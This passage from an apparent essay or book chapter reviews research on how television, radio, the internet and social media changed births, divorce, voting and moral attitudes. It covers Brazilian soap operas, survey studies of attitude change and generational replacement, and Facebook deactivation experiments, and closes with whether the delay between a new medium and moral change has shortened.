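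A change in what people do or see as normal could also last long enough to become a personal conviction. In Ryrie's account of England, some people stopped keeping the Lenten fast and only later had a reason to side with the preachers who defended them. Children who grow up where mixed marriages seem ordinary may never learn that anyone thought them wrong. That would take a generation, so Paluck's year-long experiment was too short to show it.

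## Television and family life

In 1970, 8 percent of Brazilian households owned a television set, and a Brazilian woman could expect to have 5.8 children. By 1991, 81 percent had a set and expected births had halved to 2.9. The government had no policy of limiting births, and advertising contraceptives was illegal for a time. Paluck's experiment with Rwandan radio dramas lasted a year, whereas television spread across Brazil over more than two decades, long enough for researchers to follow a lasting change in how people lived. But schooling, incomes and health care were also changing in those years, so the two trends alone are weak evidence that television caused the fall in births.

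### Soap operas and births in Brazil

Rede Globo made almost all of Brazil's soap operas, known as *novelas*. The network began broadcasting in 1965 and reached different parts of the country at different times. Of the 3,659 areas that Brazil's census uses for comparisons over time, Globo's signal reached 4 in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) used these differences in timing to test whether the programmes led women to have fewer children.

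Families in the novelas were far smaller than those of the viewers. For a 2008 draft of the study, La Ferrara and colleagues examined 115 novelas shown at peak hours between 1965 and 1999. Of the heroines under 50, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. About a quarter of all heroines were unfaithful to their partners. The novelas did not discuss family planning. Their families were small partly because a plot usually followed four or five households, and large ones would have meant too many characters. Several of the writers were in trouble with the military government and used their stories to promote ideas such as women's independence.

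La Ferrara and colleagues compared the change in births after Globo reached an area with the change over the same years in areas without a signal. The main risk of bias is that Globo reached the most developed areas first, where women already had fewer children. The researchers therefore controlled for fixed differences between areas and for changes in wealth, schooling, marriage and the number of doctors and nurses. Governments also awarded broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which makes it less likely that Globo followed falling birth rates. The best evidence is that births in an area did not fall relative to other areas in the ten years before Globo arrived, but fell immediately afterwards and stayed lower.

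A woman in an area with the signal was about 0.6 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, compared with an average of just over 9 percent. In the 2008 draft, the effect equaled that of two more years of schooling. The published estimate is 1.6 years, according to La Ferrara (2015) in *Mass Media and Social Change*. The effect was about twice as large in households whose head had never been to school, and it disappeared at around eight years of schooling.

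Over the 35 years from age 15 to 49, Globo's yearly effect adds up to about 0.2 children per woman, or roughly a fifteenth of the national fall in fertility between 1970 and 1991. This estimate is rough and leaves out any influence Globo had on the whole country at once, which a comparison between areas cannot detect.

The women who changed were mostly adults who already had children. The June 2008 version by La Ferrara and colleagues found no clear effect on women under 25, but the chance of a birth fell by about 8 percent among women aged 25 to 34 and by 11 percent among those aged 35 to 44. They stopped having children earlier rather than starting later. Generational replacement cannot explain this, because the same women changed their plans within a few years.

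### Stories, spare time and information

Television can affect births without changing anybody's values. La Ferrara's 2015 survey separates three ways it can affect births. Programmes can give people information, change what they want, or take up time they would have spent on something else, including time with a partner. Only the second could count as a change in values.

Several patterns suggest that the stories mattered, because time spent watching television would not easily explain them. Using school records for 2004, the researchers looked at the names of Brazilian fifth-graders, typically born in 1994, in 366 areas. In 33 percent of the areas where Globo had been available when the children were born, the twenty most common names included that of a leading novela character, compared with 8.5 percent of the other areas. Births also fell more among women within four years of the age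 of that year's heroine, and in the years after a novela whose heroine rose in society.

SBT, a rival network that began in 1980, showed mostly imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas. La Ferrara and colleagues found that its arrival had no significant effect on births, but the data are too limited to show that imported programmes had no effect. SBT reached few areas that did not already have Globo. In those areas, its estimated effect was a fall of 0.4 percentage points a year, not much smaller than Globo's, and the margin of error included both zero and an effect larger than Globo's.

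The census recorded births, not opinions, so it cannot show whether viewers came to think small families were better. A small 1994 focus group gives some indication. The researcher asked middle-class and poorer women to put together pictures of a television family and an ordinary one. Their television families were small, rich and happy, while their ordinary families were poor and unhappy, with more children. Wanting to live like the people on television is partly a wish for money, but it also involves a view of what makes a life worth living, which is closer to a moral value.

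### Divorce

Divorce is more clearly a moral matter, especially in a country where more than nine in ten households were Catholic. Alberto Chong and Eliana La Ferrara (2009) applied the same method to the censuses of 1970, 1980 and 1991 and found that the share of women who were divorced or separated rose by only a fraction of a percentage point after Globo's signal arrived. The increase was larger in small areas, where the signal reached more of the population.

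Brazil legalised divorce only in 1977, in the middle of this period. The law applied everywhere, so it does not by itself explain a difference between areas with and without Globo. But people in richer and more urban places may have used it sooner, and Globo tended to reach those places first. Adjusting for wealth and other characteristics reduces this problem but may not remove it. The censuses were also about ten years apart, so they cannot show whether marriages broke up one year or eight years after the signal arrived.

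Divorce can rise without anyone changing their mind about marriage. An unhappy wife who had always thought it acceptable to leave might do so once television showed her that other women had. In that case, perceived norms would have changed, as in Paluck's Rwandan experiment.

### Cable television in Indian villages

In *The Power of TV*, the economists Jensen and Oster (2009) studied attitudes in rural India using interviews with women in 180 villages across five states between 2001 and 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during those years, so Jensen and Oster could compare changes in women's answers there with changes in the other villages.

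Within about two years of their villages gaining cable, women named fewer situations in which they thought a husband could justifiably beat his wife, were less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and reported more say in household decisions. Over the same period, more girls went to school, and women had fewer births, mainly because they waited longer between them. Some of these effects were as large as the difference between women five years apart in schooling, and they brought rural attitudes much closer to urban ones.

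This speed is surprising because many scholars thought such beliefs would change only when women gained land, wages or education. Iversen and Palmer-Jones reanalysed the study in *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India* (2014), using data and code that Jensen and Oster supplied. They reproduced most of the results, but raised several objections in the final version, *All You Need is Cable TV?* (2019). They found that cable had no effect on women without any education. When they combined the survey answers into scores in a way they thought better supported by theory, the effect on attitudes to violence shrank and the effect on autonomy weakened. They also found errors in how Jensen and Oster constructed the school enrolment figures.

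Iversen and Palmer-Jones also worried that the data were too limited to detect effects reliably. This weakens both the original results and their own finding about uneducated women, since a real effect in one group is easy to miss when only 21 villages changed. Still, it is puzzling that television had its strongest effect on the least educated households in Brazil but no detected effect on uneducated women in India. One possible reason is that Globo wrote its novelas in everyday Brazilian speech for a national audience, whereas an Indian villager who had never been to school might struggle to follow programmes made for city viewers.

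The survey answers may also be unreliable. A woman who has watched city families on television for a year may have learned that educated people disapprove of wife-beating, and may give an interviewer the answer that sounds respectable. The longer gaps between births are harder to explain this way. Cable probably changed what rural women were willing to say and do, but how much is uncertain.

In a 2015 survey, La Ferrara looked for similar effects in Nigeria by estimating from the terrain how well each district could receive the national television network. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, women were 1.3 percentage points (about a sixth) less likely to say that they intended to have their daughters circumcised. They were also 7.6 points less likely to have been circumcised themselves. This second result is a reason for caution. Most Nigerian women who have been circumcised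 were small children at the time, so television could explain the difference only if the signal was already there decades earlier. Districts with good reception may always have had different customs.

### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

In 2009 the American channel MTV began showing *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about teenage girls coping with pregnancy, birth and strained schooling and relationships. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that the show reduced teenage births by 4.3 percent within eighteen months. In their working paper, they calculated that this was 24 percent of the total decline over the period.

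Teenagers who watched the series may have differed from those who did not, so Kearney and Levine used an instrumental variable, the ratings of other MTV programmes in each area before the series began. Areas where many young people already watched MTV were likely to have more viewers of the new series. The method works only if teenage births in those areas would have followed the same trend as elsewhere without the series.

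The economists David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner disputed the claim that MTV's *16 and Pregnant* reduced teenage births. In *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (2016), they reported that birth rates in areas with many and few MTV viewers were already following different trends before the series began. In *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* (2018), they extended the data further back and ran placebo tests, which applied the same method to earlier years. The tests found an "effect" even in years long before the series existed.

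Kearney and Levine had also found that internet searches and tweets about birth control and abortion rose when new episodes came out. In *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, Jaeger and colleagues included the weeks without new episodes, and the link became statistically insignificant or negative. Kearney and Levine (2016) welcomed the replication in the first critique but defended their work. The placebo result is still damaging, because a method that finds an effect before the cause exists cannot be trusted to measure it afterwards. The Brazilian study passed the equivalent test, since Globo's future arrival did not predict lower births.

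Even if Kearney and Levine are right about the series, their finding is weak evidence of a change in moral values. The series showed teenagers how hard early motherhood is, and a girl could start using contraception for that reason without changing her views on sex or marriage.

### Gerbner's cultivation theory

George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, thought that studies of single programmes missed the main effect of television. From the 1970s he argued that, over years of steady viewing, people absorb a picture of the world from the patterns that all programmes share. He called this process cultivation.

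Gerbner's team first recorded what American television showed. In prime time, men outnumbered women by three to one and crime was at least ten times as common as in real life, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*. The team then asked heavy and light viewers questions whose answers were different on television and in real life. The "cultivation differential" was the difference between the percentages of otherwise comparable heavy and light viewers who gave the answer television suggested. In an example from A First Look, a companion site to a communication textbook, heavy viewers guessed that 5 percent of people work in law enforcement, while light viewers guessed 1 percent. Heavy viewers were also more suspicious of other people's motives, which he called the "mean world syndrome".

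Guesses about the number of police officers are factual beliefs, not moral values, but cultivation researchers also argued that American television encouraged restrictive views of personal morality, women's roles and minority rights. Their theory predicts that viewers will move towards the world on the screen, whatever it is like. It is therefore compatible with the results from Brazil and India, where television was associated with more independence for women. American prime time was more conservative than the lives of much of its audience, while the Brazilian novelas were more liberal than the lives of their viewers.

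The measured effects are small. Morgan and Shanahan combined the results of twenty years of research and found an average correlation of .09 between how much people watched and how far their answers matched the world shown on television, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If viewers are split equally into heavy and light, this corresponds to an effect size (d) of about 0.18, just below Cohen's threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. Gerbner's defenders reply that a small influence in the same direction on nearly everyone can change a whole society over decades. This is possible, but comparing individuals cannot confirm it.

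By the 1970s, television reached almost everyone in the United States. Even light viewers watched some and lived among people who watched more, so the gap between light and heavy viewers may be much smaller than television's total effect. A second problem is that heavy viewers are more often elderly, poor or unwell. In Toronto in 1979, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald found that the link between viewing and fear of crime largely disappeared once they accounted for the amount of crime in each neighbourhood. People in dangerous areas had good reason both to be afraid and to stay at home watching television. The first problem would lower the figure of .09 and the second would raise it, so nobody can say whether it is too low or too high.

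Later researchers also disagreed about whether total hours of viewing matter most, as Gerbner thought, or the kind of programme. Some found that watching news predicted fear of crime better than total viewing did. Most cultivation surveys question people only once, so they cannot show when a belief changed or how long the lag was.

### Berlusconi's viewers

To measure a slow effect properly, researchers need places that received television at different times and records of what people there did decades later, and such evidence is rare. DellaVigna and La Ferrara concluded in *Economic and Social Impacts of the Media* (2015) that credible estimates of long-run effects exist for some topics and media but not for others.

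Italy is one of the exceptions. In the early 1980s Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, reached some parts of the country a few years before others. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compares places with early and late access. According to an earlier version of the study, the network showed only light entertainment until 1985, so early viewers saw no political messages on it before then. Yet when Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, people who had received the network early were more likely to vote for his party, and the difference persisted through five elections.

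The effect came mainly from the heaviest viewers, who were the very young and the elderly. Durante and colleagues found that people who had watched this entertainment as children were less civic-minded as adults and did less well on measures of cognitive skill, and concluded that this made these viewers more open to Berlusconi's populist rhetoric. That cannot explain the effect among the elderly, who grew up long before Mediaset existed. Loyalty to the channels is a likelier reason for them, since Berlusconi owned the network and it later added news programmes.

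In the United States, where television reached some cities earlier than others in the 1940s and 1950s, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that it did no general harm to children's test scores, and that children who spoke another language at home did better in English. La Ferrara's explanation is that television replaced hours in which those children would have heard little English, whereas young Italians may have given up reading or activities with other people. In Indonesia, Benjamin Olken found that villages that received more channels had fewer social groups and lower attendance at them, which suggests one way entertainment could weaken civic life.

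The table sets out how long each effect took to appear after people gained access to the programmes.

| Programmes | Outcome | Time to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Globo novelas, Brazil | Fewer births | About a year |
| Globo novelas, Brazil | More divorce and separation | Up to ten years, between censuses |
| Cable television, rural India | Attitudes to women, fewer births | One to two years |
| *16 and Pregnant*, United States | Fewer teenage births | Up to eighteen months, disputed |
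| Mediaset entertainment, Italy | Votes for Berlusconi | About ten years, then lasting well over a decade |

Television could therefore affect births within a year or two and political outlook over decades. The political lag is harder to measure, though. A woman can decide at any time not to have another child, and the census records the result. Italians could not vote for Berlusconi before he stood for election, and a child who was five in 1983 could not vote until 1996. Viewers' outlook may have changed years earlier, but election results from the 1980s could not have shown it.

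## Surveys, generations and the internet, 1970 to 2022

Researchers can date a change in outlook much more closely by asking a new sample of adults the same question every year or two than by studying election results. The best-known American survey of this kind, the General Social Survey (GSS), began in 1972, when more than 40 percent of American adults supported laws against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that the researchers dropped the question.

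Either the supporters had changed their minds, or they had died and been replaced by younger people with other views. Several historians of the Reformation suspected that ordinary belief changed mainly in the second way, but they had no repeated surveys of sixteenth-century villagers to test this. Modern repeated surveys made it possible to distinguish the two. The distinction affects estimates of how long a medium takes to change moral values, because one that changes adults' minds could alter a society's values within a few years, while one that shapes only the young would need decades.

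### Mannheim, Ryder and Inglehart

In 1928, the sociologist Karl Mannheim set out the theory behind generational replacement, arguing that people form their basic outlook in youth and interpret later events through it. He defined a generation as people who are born in the same years and also take part in the same historical events, though groups among them may respond in opposite ways. *Discourse of Generations*, an interview study of how two age groups in the American Midwest talk about same-sex marriage, separates the cultural process that forms generations from the demographic fact that the old die and the young grow up.

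In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965, reprinted 1985), the demographer Norman Ryder used the term "demographic metabolism" for the continual replacement of a society's members by new cohorts, each made up of everyone born in the same period. This replacement allows a society to outlive its members, and it also means that a society's values can change without any individual changing theirs.

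Ronald Inglehart, an American political scientist, applied the idea to moral priorities in *The Silent Revolution* (1977). Surveys in six Western European countries in 1970 asked people to choose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, protecting free speech, and giving people more say in government. Inglehart called those who chose order and prices materialists, and those who chose free speech and more say postmaterialists. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among the oldest people, but the two groups were about equal among the youngest. He thought people who grew up with war and hunger kept wanting security, while those who grew up in the prosperous years after 1945 took it for granted. He therefore explained the difference by affluence, as Baumard later did for the Axial Age, and not by television.

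A single survey could not prove Inglehart right, since the young might have become materialists as they aged. Later surveys mostly supported him, because the cohorts stayed far apart as they grew older, though all of them moved towards materialism when inflation was high. Even repeated surveys cannot fully separate the effects of ageing, historical events and cohort differences. A person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year, so the same figures can fit different mixtures of the three. Most of the methodological work in this field has gone into trying to separate them (Fosse and Winship, 2023).

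### How fast replacement can work

Suppose adulthood lasts 60 years, and each year one-sixtieth of adults die and the same number of young people replace them. Suppose also that 80 percent of the newcomers hold some new value, that 20 percent of the original adults do, and that nobody changes their mind. The share of adults holding the value then rises by one percentage point a year, because the 60-point difference between the newcomers and the people they replace is spread over 60 years. The share reaches half after 30 years and 80 percent after 60.

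The same sum works for other gaps. The yearly rise is the newcomers' share minus the elders' share, divided by the length of adulthood.

| New adults who hold the value | Elders who hold it | Rise per year (percentage points) | Years until half the population holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.67 | 30 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.00 | 30 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.67 | 45 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.33 | never |

These cases all assume that the young differ sharply from their elders from the first year. If the share of newcomers holding the value instead started at 20 percent and rose by one percentage point a year, it would take 60 years for half the population to hold the value, by which time 80 percent of newcomers would. In the first 30 years, the population's share would rise by only 7.5 points, and an observer could easily conclude that little was happening.

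The top row shows that even if every newcomer held a value that every elder rejected, replacement could raise its share by only about 1.7 points a year. If a value spreads faster than that for long, some adults must be changing their minds. Most attitudes change far more slowly. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld (2017) found an average change of 0.34 points a year across 483 attitudes that the GSS had measured repeatedly between 1972 and 2016. Replacement alone would produce about that rate if the young and old differed by 20 points.

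### How often adults change their minds

Average views can change slowly even when many individuals change their minds, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. To measure individual change, researchers need panel surveys, which question the same people several times. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used GSS panels from 2006 to 2014, in which people answered the same questions three times over four years.

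The study compared two models of how people answer the same question three times. In the first, people update their views as they go, so the best guess at someone's third answer is their second. In the other, each person has a settled position and their answers vary around it, so the first and second answers predict the third equally well, and their average is the best guess.

Kiley and Vaisey give the example of a question about whether abortion should be legal after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer at the second interview. If all of their answers had only fluctuated around a settled view, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again at the third interview. In fact 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. That count is a little low. If some people changed for good and the rest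 split evenly, the number who changed for good must be about 37, or 1.6 percent of the sample, which is still very few.

They tested 183 items in this way. About 40 percent showed no lasting change, including many on abortion, race, gender and civil liberties. On most of the others, by their count, fewer than 1 percent of people changed for good, and the share did not exceed 5 percent on any item. Adults aged 30 or under changed more than older people on some questions. They found evidence of lasting change only among the younger group on whether people can be trusted and whether respondents called themselves liberal or conservative.

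The method would miss an effect of media that moved everyone the same distance in the same direction, because the model would attribute the shift to the survey year and not count it as individual change. Errors in recording answers also make people look more settled than they are, and four years is a short time to observe slow change.

Longer panels find somewhat more movement. The sociologist Philipp Lersch analysed 428 questions from panels lasting between 3 and 36 years, and concluded that people did change on most of them. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lersch's average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years, roughly a third of what Cohen called a small effect. Edelmann and colleagues then examined 609 questions from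 seven panels in five countries. On average, change during the survey accounted for less than 10 percent of the lasting variation in people's answers, and the rest came from differences that were already there when it began. Change accounted for a smaller share among American college graduates than among other Americans on more than 80 percent of the GSS questions.

Adults can change, but in ordinary times they seldom change enough to reshape a society, and the differences between them mostly date from before researchers first surveyed them. Edelmann and colleagues think most of those differences begin before age 18, and call for more panel studies of young people.

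### Same-sex relationships, where all ages changed

Attitudes to same-sex relationships are the main exception. In 1988, 11.6 percent of Americans agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry, and in 2016, 59.2 percent did. Rosenfeld puts the trend at 1.76 percentage points a year, slightly faster than generational replacement alone could produce even if all the young were in favor and all the old opposed. Neither group was close to unanimous, so many adults must have changed their minds. In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, Lee and Mutz (2018) also judged the shift too fast for generational replacement to be the only cause, and used a panel from 2008 to 2016 to look for others.

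The GSS also includes a directly moral question, whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. The proportion answering "always wrong" fell from 77 percent in 1991 to 66 percent in 1993. Until about 1990 every generation had been growing more hostile as it aged. Then people of around 20, 40 and 60 all became less hostile at nearly the same time. Ageing or upbringing would not change the views of such different people at once, so the cause must have been something in the period itself.

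Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, estimated how much of the change came from each source. They counted only people who said same-sex relationships were "not wrong at all", whose share rose from 11.8 percent in 1973 to 58.3 percent in 2018. The table shows the change in percentage points. The parts are straight-line estimates, so they do not add up exactly to the actual rise.

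| Period | Change within cohorts | Generational replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | –4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| Whole period | +27.2 | +17.4 |

For the first eighteen years, younger and more tolerant people replaced their elders, but adults already in the population became less tolerant, so overall tolerance hardly changed. After 1991, existing adults also became more tolerant, and this raised overall tolerance more than generational replacement did.

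Rosenfeld offers two explanations for the turn. The first is that in 1992 Bill Clinton became the first major-party presidential nominee to embrace gay Americans openly, and people with little personal experience of an issue tend to follow prominent politicians. The second is that gay people were coming out to their friends and families in large numbers, partly because the AIDS crisis had forced them to organise. In Newsweek surveys, 22.6 percent of Americans said in 1985 that they had a gay friend or acquaintance, and 67 percent did in 2008. This share passed half around 1995, and approval of same-sex marriage passed half about 17 years later, around 2012. Rosenfeld estimates that someone with a gay friend was 53 percent likely to support same-sex marriage, compared with 35 percent for an otherwise similar person without one. People may come out mainly to friends they expect to be sympathetic,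 which could account for part of this gap even though Rosenfeld adjusted for politics, region and age.

The media probably played a part in this. Kranjac and Wagmiller mention gay characters in popular television series and the comedian Ellen DeGeneres, who came out in 1997. But by 1992 television had been in nearly every American home for decades and few Americans had used the internet, so the arrival of a new medium cannot explain the timing. Instead, politicians, programme makers and neighbours changed what they were willing to say.

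Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2022, then fell to 65 percent by May 2026. Among Republicans it fell from 55 to 37 percent, while among Democrats it stayed at 87 percent. The share of all adults who called gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable fell seven points from 2022 to 2023. Generational replacement should have kept raising support, so some adults must have turned against it. Some of the people who changed their views in the 2010s may have adopted what they thought was the accepted view, much as Paluck's Rwandan listeners did, and then dropped it when their party's leaders did.

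Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change in individuals' views on all six of their questions about gay rights. They found little on legalising marijuana, where opinion had also shifted a great deal, and attributed that shift mainly to younger generations replacing older ones. They suggest that adults update their views when an issue gets a lot of public attention and well-known people change sides. Attention is limited, so only a few issues can change this way at once.

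### Mobile internet and trust in government

The internet reached most people in rich countries within about fifteen years of the first popular web browsers, then spread worldwide through mobile phones. Third-generation (3G) networks were the first that let people browse freely and watch videos on a phone. The largest study of the internet's political effects, *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021), combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. It compared regions of the same country that gained coverage at different times.

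In the average region, 39 percent of the population gained access to 3G during the decade. This reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent. In a region that went from no coverage to full coverage, the fall would be about 6 points. Confidence had not been falling faster in the regions that gained coverage before 3G arrived. The result held when Guriev and colleagues used lightning as an instrumental variable. Frequent strikes cause power surges, which make networks more expensive to build and maintain, and so slow the spread of coverage for reasons unrelated to politics.

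3G coverage lowered confidence in government only where the government did not censor the internet, and the drop was larger where it did censor newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised confidence. Real corruption scandals also raised perceived corruption more in regions with coverage. These patterns fit the view that people learned something true about their rulers, but false stories spread over the same networks, and the data could not show how much they contributed.

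The same expansion reduced governing parties' vote share in European elections by an average of 4.7 percentage points. Populist parties gained votes, but other opposition parties did not. Information about corruption does not explain that difference, since any opposition party could have benefited from it.

Losing confidence in a government is mostly a change of factual belief. A voter who stops trusting a minister after seeing a video of the minister's undeclared villa already thought that stealing public money was wrong. Like German radio, mobile internet changed what people knew and how they voted within a few years, but the study does not show that it changed their idea of right and wrong.

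### Leaving religion

Religion is closer to moral values, and the timing of its decline in the United States suggests a possible link to the internet. The share of Americans with no religious affiliation rose from about 8 percent in 1990 to 18 percent in 2010, the period in which most Americans went online. Using GSS data, the computer scientist Allen Downey found in *Religious affiliation, education and Internet use* (2014) that people who spent more time online were less likely to have a religion, even after adjusting for education, income and upbringing. Downey estimated that internet use could account for about a fifth of the fall in affiliation.

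This is a correlation, and people who are already drifting away from a church may spend more time online. The rise also began slightly too early for the internet to have started it. The sociologists Michael Hout and Claude Fischer attribute the rise to generational replacement and to a political reaction, in which moderate and liberal Americans stopped calling themselves religious because they associated religion with the Christian right. By Downey's estimate, other causes account for four-fifths of the change.

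But if the internet did lead some adults to leave their churches, they probably did not return. Kiley and Vaisey found that changes in religious activity were among the more lasting in their data, because people who start or stop attending also gain or lose friends who make the habit easier to keep.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Randomised experiments avoid the problem that people choose whether to go online. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American users about $100 to stay off Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Compared with users who kept their accounts, they knew less about the news, felt slightly happier, and held less polarised views on political issues. Their dislike of the opposing party did not clearly change. Nejla Asimovic and colleagues ran a similar experiment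 in Bosnia and Herzegovina during a week of genocide commemorations in 2019. Unexpectedly, people who left Facebook came to think slightly worse of other ethnic groups, perhaps because those living among their own group met few people from other groups offline.

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on a far larger scale, with more than 35,000 participants. They paid some users to deactivate one of the two platforms for the six weeks before the presidential election and others to do so for only one week. The longer break reduced political activity, mainly online. Its effects on polarisation, belief that the election was legitimate and turnout were all close to zero, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects.

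Other teams worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change what people saw while they kept using the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. For three months, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of an order chosen by an algorithm. Others saw no reshared posts, and another group saw about a third less from people and pages that shared their politics. None of these changes had a detectable effect on users' political attitudes. A Cato Institute brief reports that political advertisements on the two platforms also had at most a minimal effect on political outcomes in 2020.

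Critics pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, so the comparison group was not seeing its usual feed. The change could have hidden some of the normal algorithm's effect, but it does not explain why leaving altogether made so little difference.

More recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have found effects on political attitudes. In a 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to show users more or fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party. After ten days, users' feelings towards that party had shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported in 2026 that users who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed for seven weeks became more conservative on several current issues. Switching the algorithm off did not move people back, partly because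 the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. Neither feed changed which party people supported.

### How a null experiment and a long-run change can both be right

The result on X weakens a common inference from the 2020 studies, that a platform never influenced people's views if those views stay the same when people leave it. If people keep the views they learned on a platform, taking it away for six weeks will show no effect, even if they learned a great deal there over the previous ten years. A null result from such an experiment is therefore better evidence that people's views don't depend on continued use of a medium than that the medium never influenced those views.

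Very small effects could also add up. Suppose six weeks of use moves a person's attitude by 0.005 standard deviations, far too little for even the 2020 experiment to detect. If every six weeks added as much and nothing faded, the change would reach 0.43 standard deviations after ten years, close to what Cohen called a medium effect. But Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that most short-term change in adults does fade. If all of it fades, ten years of use would leave a person's attitude where it started.

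Experiments on individuals also leave the rest of society unchanged. A woman who leaves Facebook for six weeks still talks to friends who use it, watches journalists who take stories from it, and votes for candidates who campaign on it. If Facebook changed her country through these people, the change would affect both her and the comparison group, so the experiment could miss it. Gerbner's comparisons of light and heavy television viewers had the same problem.

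Perhaps the most important limit of these experiments is that all the participants were adults, whose views were mostly settled. Suppose a medium has no effect on adults but makes the young people who grow up with it 12 percentage points more likely to hold some value. An experiment on adults would correctly find nothing. As those young people replaced older generations, the share of the population holding the value would rise by 0.2 points a year. The 2-point rise in the first decade would be too small for an ordinary opinion poll to distinguish from chance, and the full 12-point rise would take 60 years. Researchers found that the television some Italians watched as children made them less civic-minded as adults, which suggests that such effects are possible, but nobody has yet followed a generation raised on social media for long enough to look for them.

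## Whether the lags have become shorter

Moral change seems to follow each new communication medium sooner than it followed the last. The popular argument is that writing took millennia to change moral values, print took decades and broadcasting took years, so AI assistants will take months. This combines four claims: each medium spreads faster than the one before, moral change has followed each one after a shorter delay, the faster spread explains the shorter delay, and AI assistants are spreading fastest of all.

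In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that a fundamental change in technology took a century or two around the year 1000 but only a few years by 2001, and that the pace was doubling every decade. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) counts the Reformation among the effects of Gutenberg's press and describes recent months as "the slowest pace of AI-driven change we will ever see". Kurzweil was writing about technology, so extending his claim to moral values needs its own evidence.

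### The cases side by side

The table lists the main cases from earlier periods. The last column rates the evidence that the medium caused the change.

| Case | Start point | End point | Lag | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and ethical religion | First accounts, about 3000 BCE | Middle of the Axial Age, 500 BCE | 2,500 years | Weak, and the dates are disputed |
| Greek alphabet and criticism of the gods | About 750 BCE | Xenophanes, about 540 BCE | 200 years | Weak |
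| Print and Protestant doctrine | Gutenberg's Bible, 1455 | Luther's theses, 1517 | 62 years | Weak |
| Print and Protestant cities | Gutenberg's Bible, 1455 | A third of German-speaking cities Protestant, 1530 | 75 years | Moderate |
| Korean stories of filial duty | Illustrated book, 1434 | Eldest sons take over inheritance and rites, later 17th century | About 250 years | Weak |
| Novels and equal rights | *Pamela*, 1740 | American Declaration of Independence, 1776 | 36 years | Weak |
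| Radio and the Nazi vote | Nazi control of stations, January 1933 | Election, March 1933 | 5 weeks | Fairly strong, for votes |
| Radio and the Rwandan genocide | RTLM begins, July 1993 | Killing, from April 1994 | 9 months | Fairly strong, for about a tenth of the violence |
| Television and births in Brazil | Globo's signal arrives | Births fall | About 1 year | Fairly strong |
| Cable television and wife-beating in India | Cable arrives | Fewer women call it justified | 1 to 2 years | Moderate |
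| Television and Italian politics | Mediaset arrives, early 1980s | Votes for Berlusconi, 1994 | About 10 years | Fairly strong |

The lags get shorter down the table, but their start and end points also change. Most of the long lags run from the arrival of a medium to a turning point in a whole society. Most of the short ones run from the day a signal or message reached particular places to the first measurable response there. For example, births in Brazil responded to Globo within about a year, but Globo accounted for only a small part of the national decline.

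The evidence of causation is also better for the shorter lags. Researchers can compare places with and without a medium only while some places still lack it, usually a few years in the modern cases, so slower effects go unmeasured.

The starting dates for these lags are also debatable. Presses were common in Western Europe by about 1480, but the journalist Jeff Jarvis told the World Economic Forum (2024) that print became commonplace only around 1600, with Montaigne's essays, Cervantes's novel and the first newspapers. If the lag is measured from then, the Reformation came before the wide adoption of print.

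### How fast technologies spread

Technologies reach most countries sooner than they used to. The economists Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted them an average of 47 years after their invention, and that newer ones arrived sooner. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026). They estimated when each technology arrived in a country from how its use grew afterwards. The average time from invention to arrival was 51 years for both the telegraph and the telephone, 14 for the personal computer, 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks.

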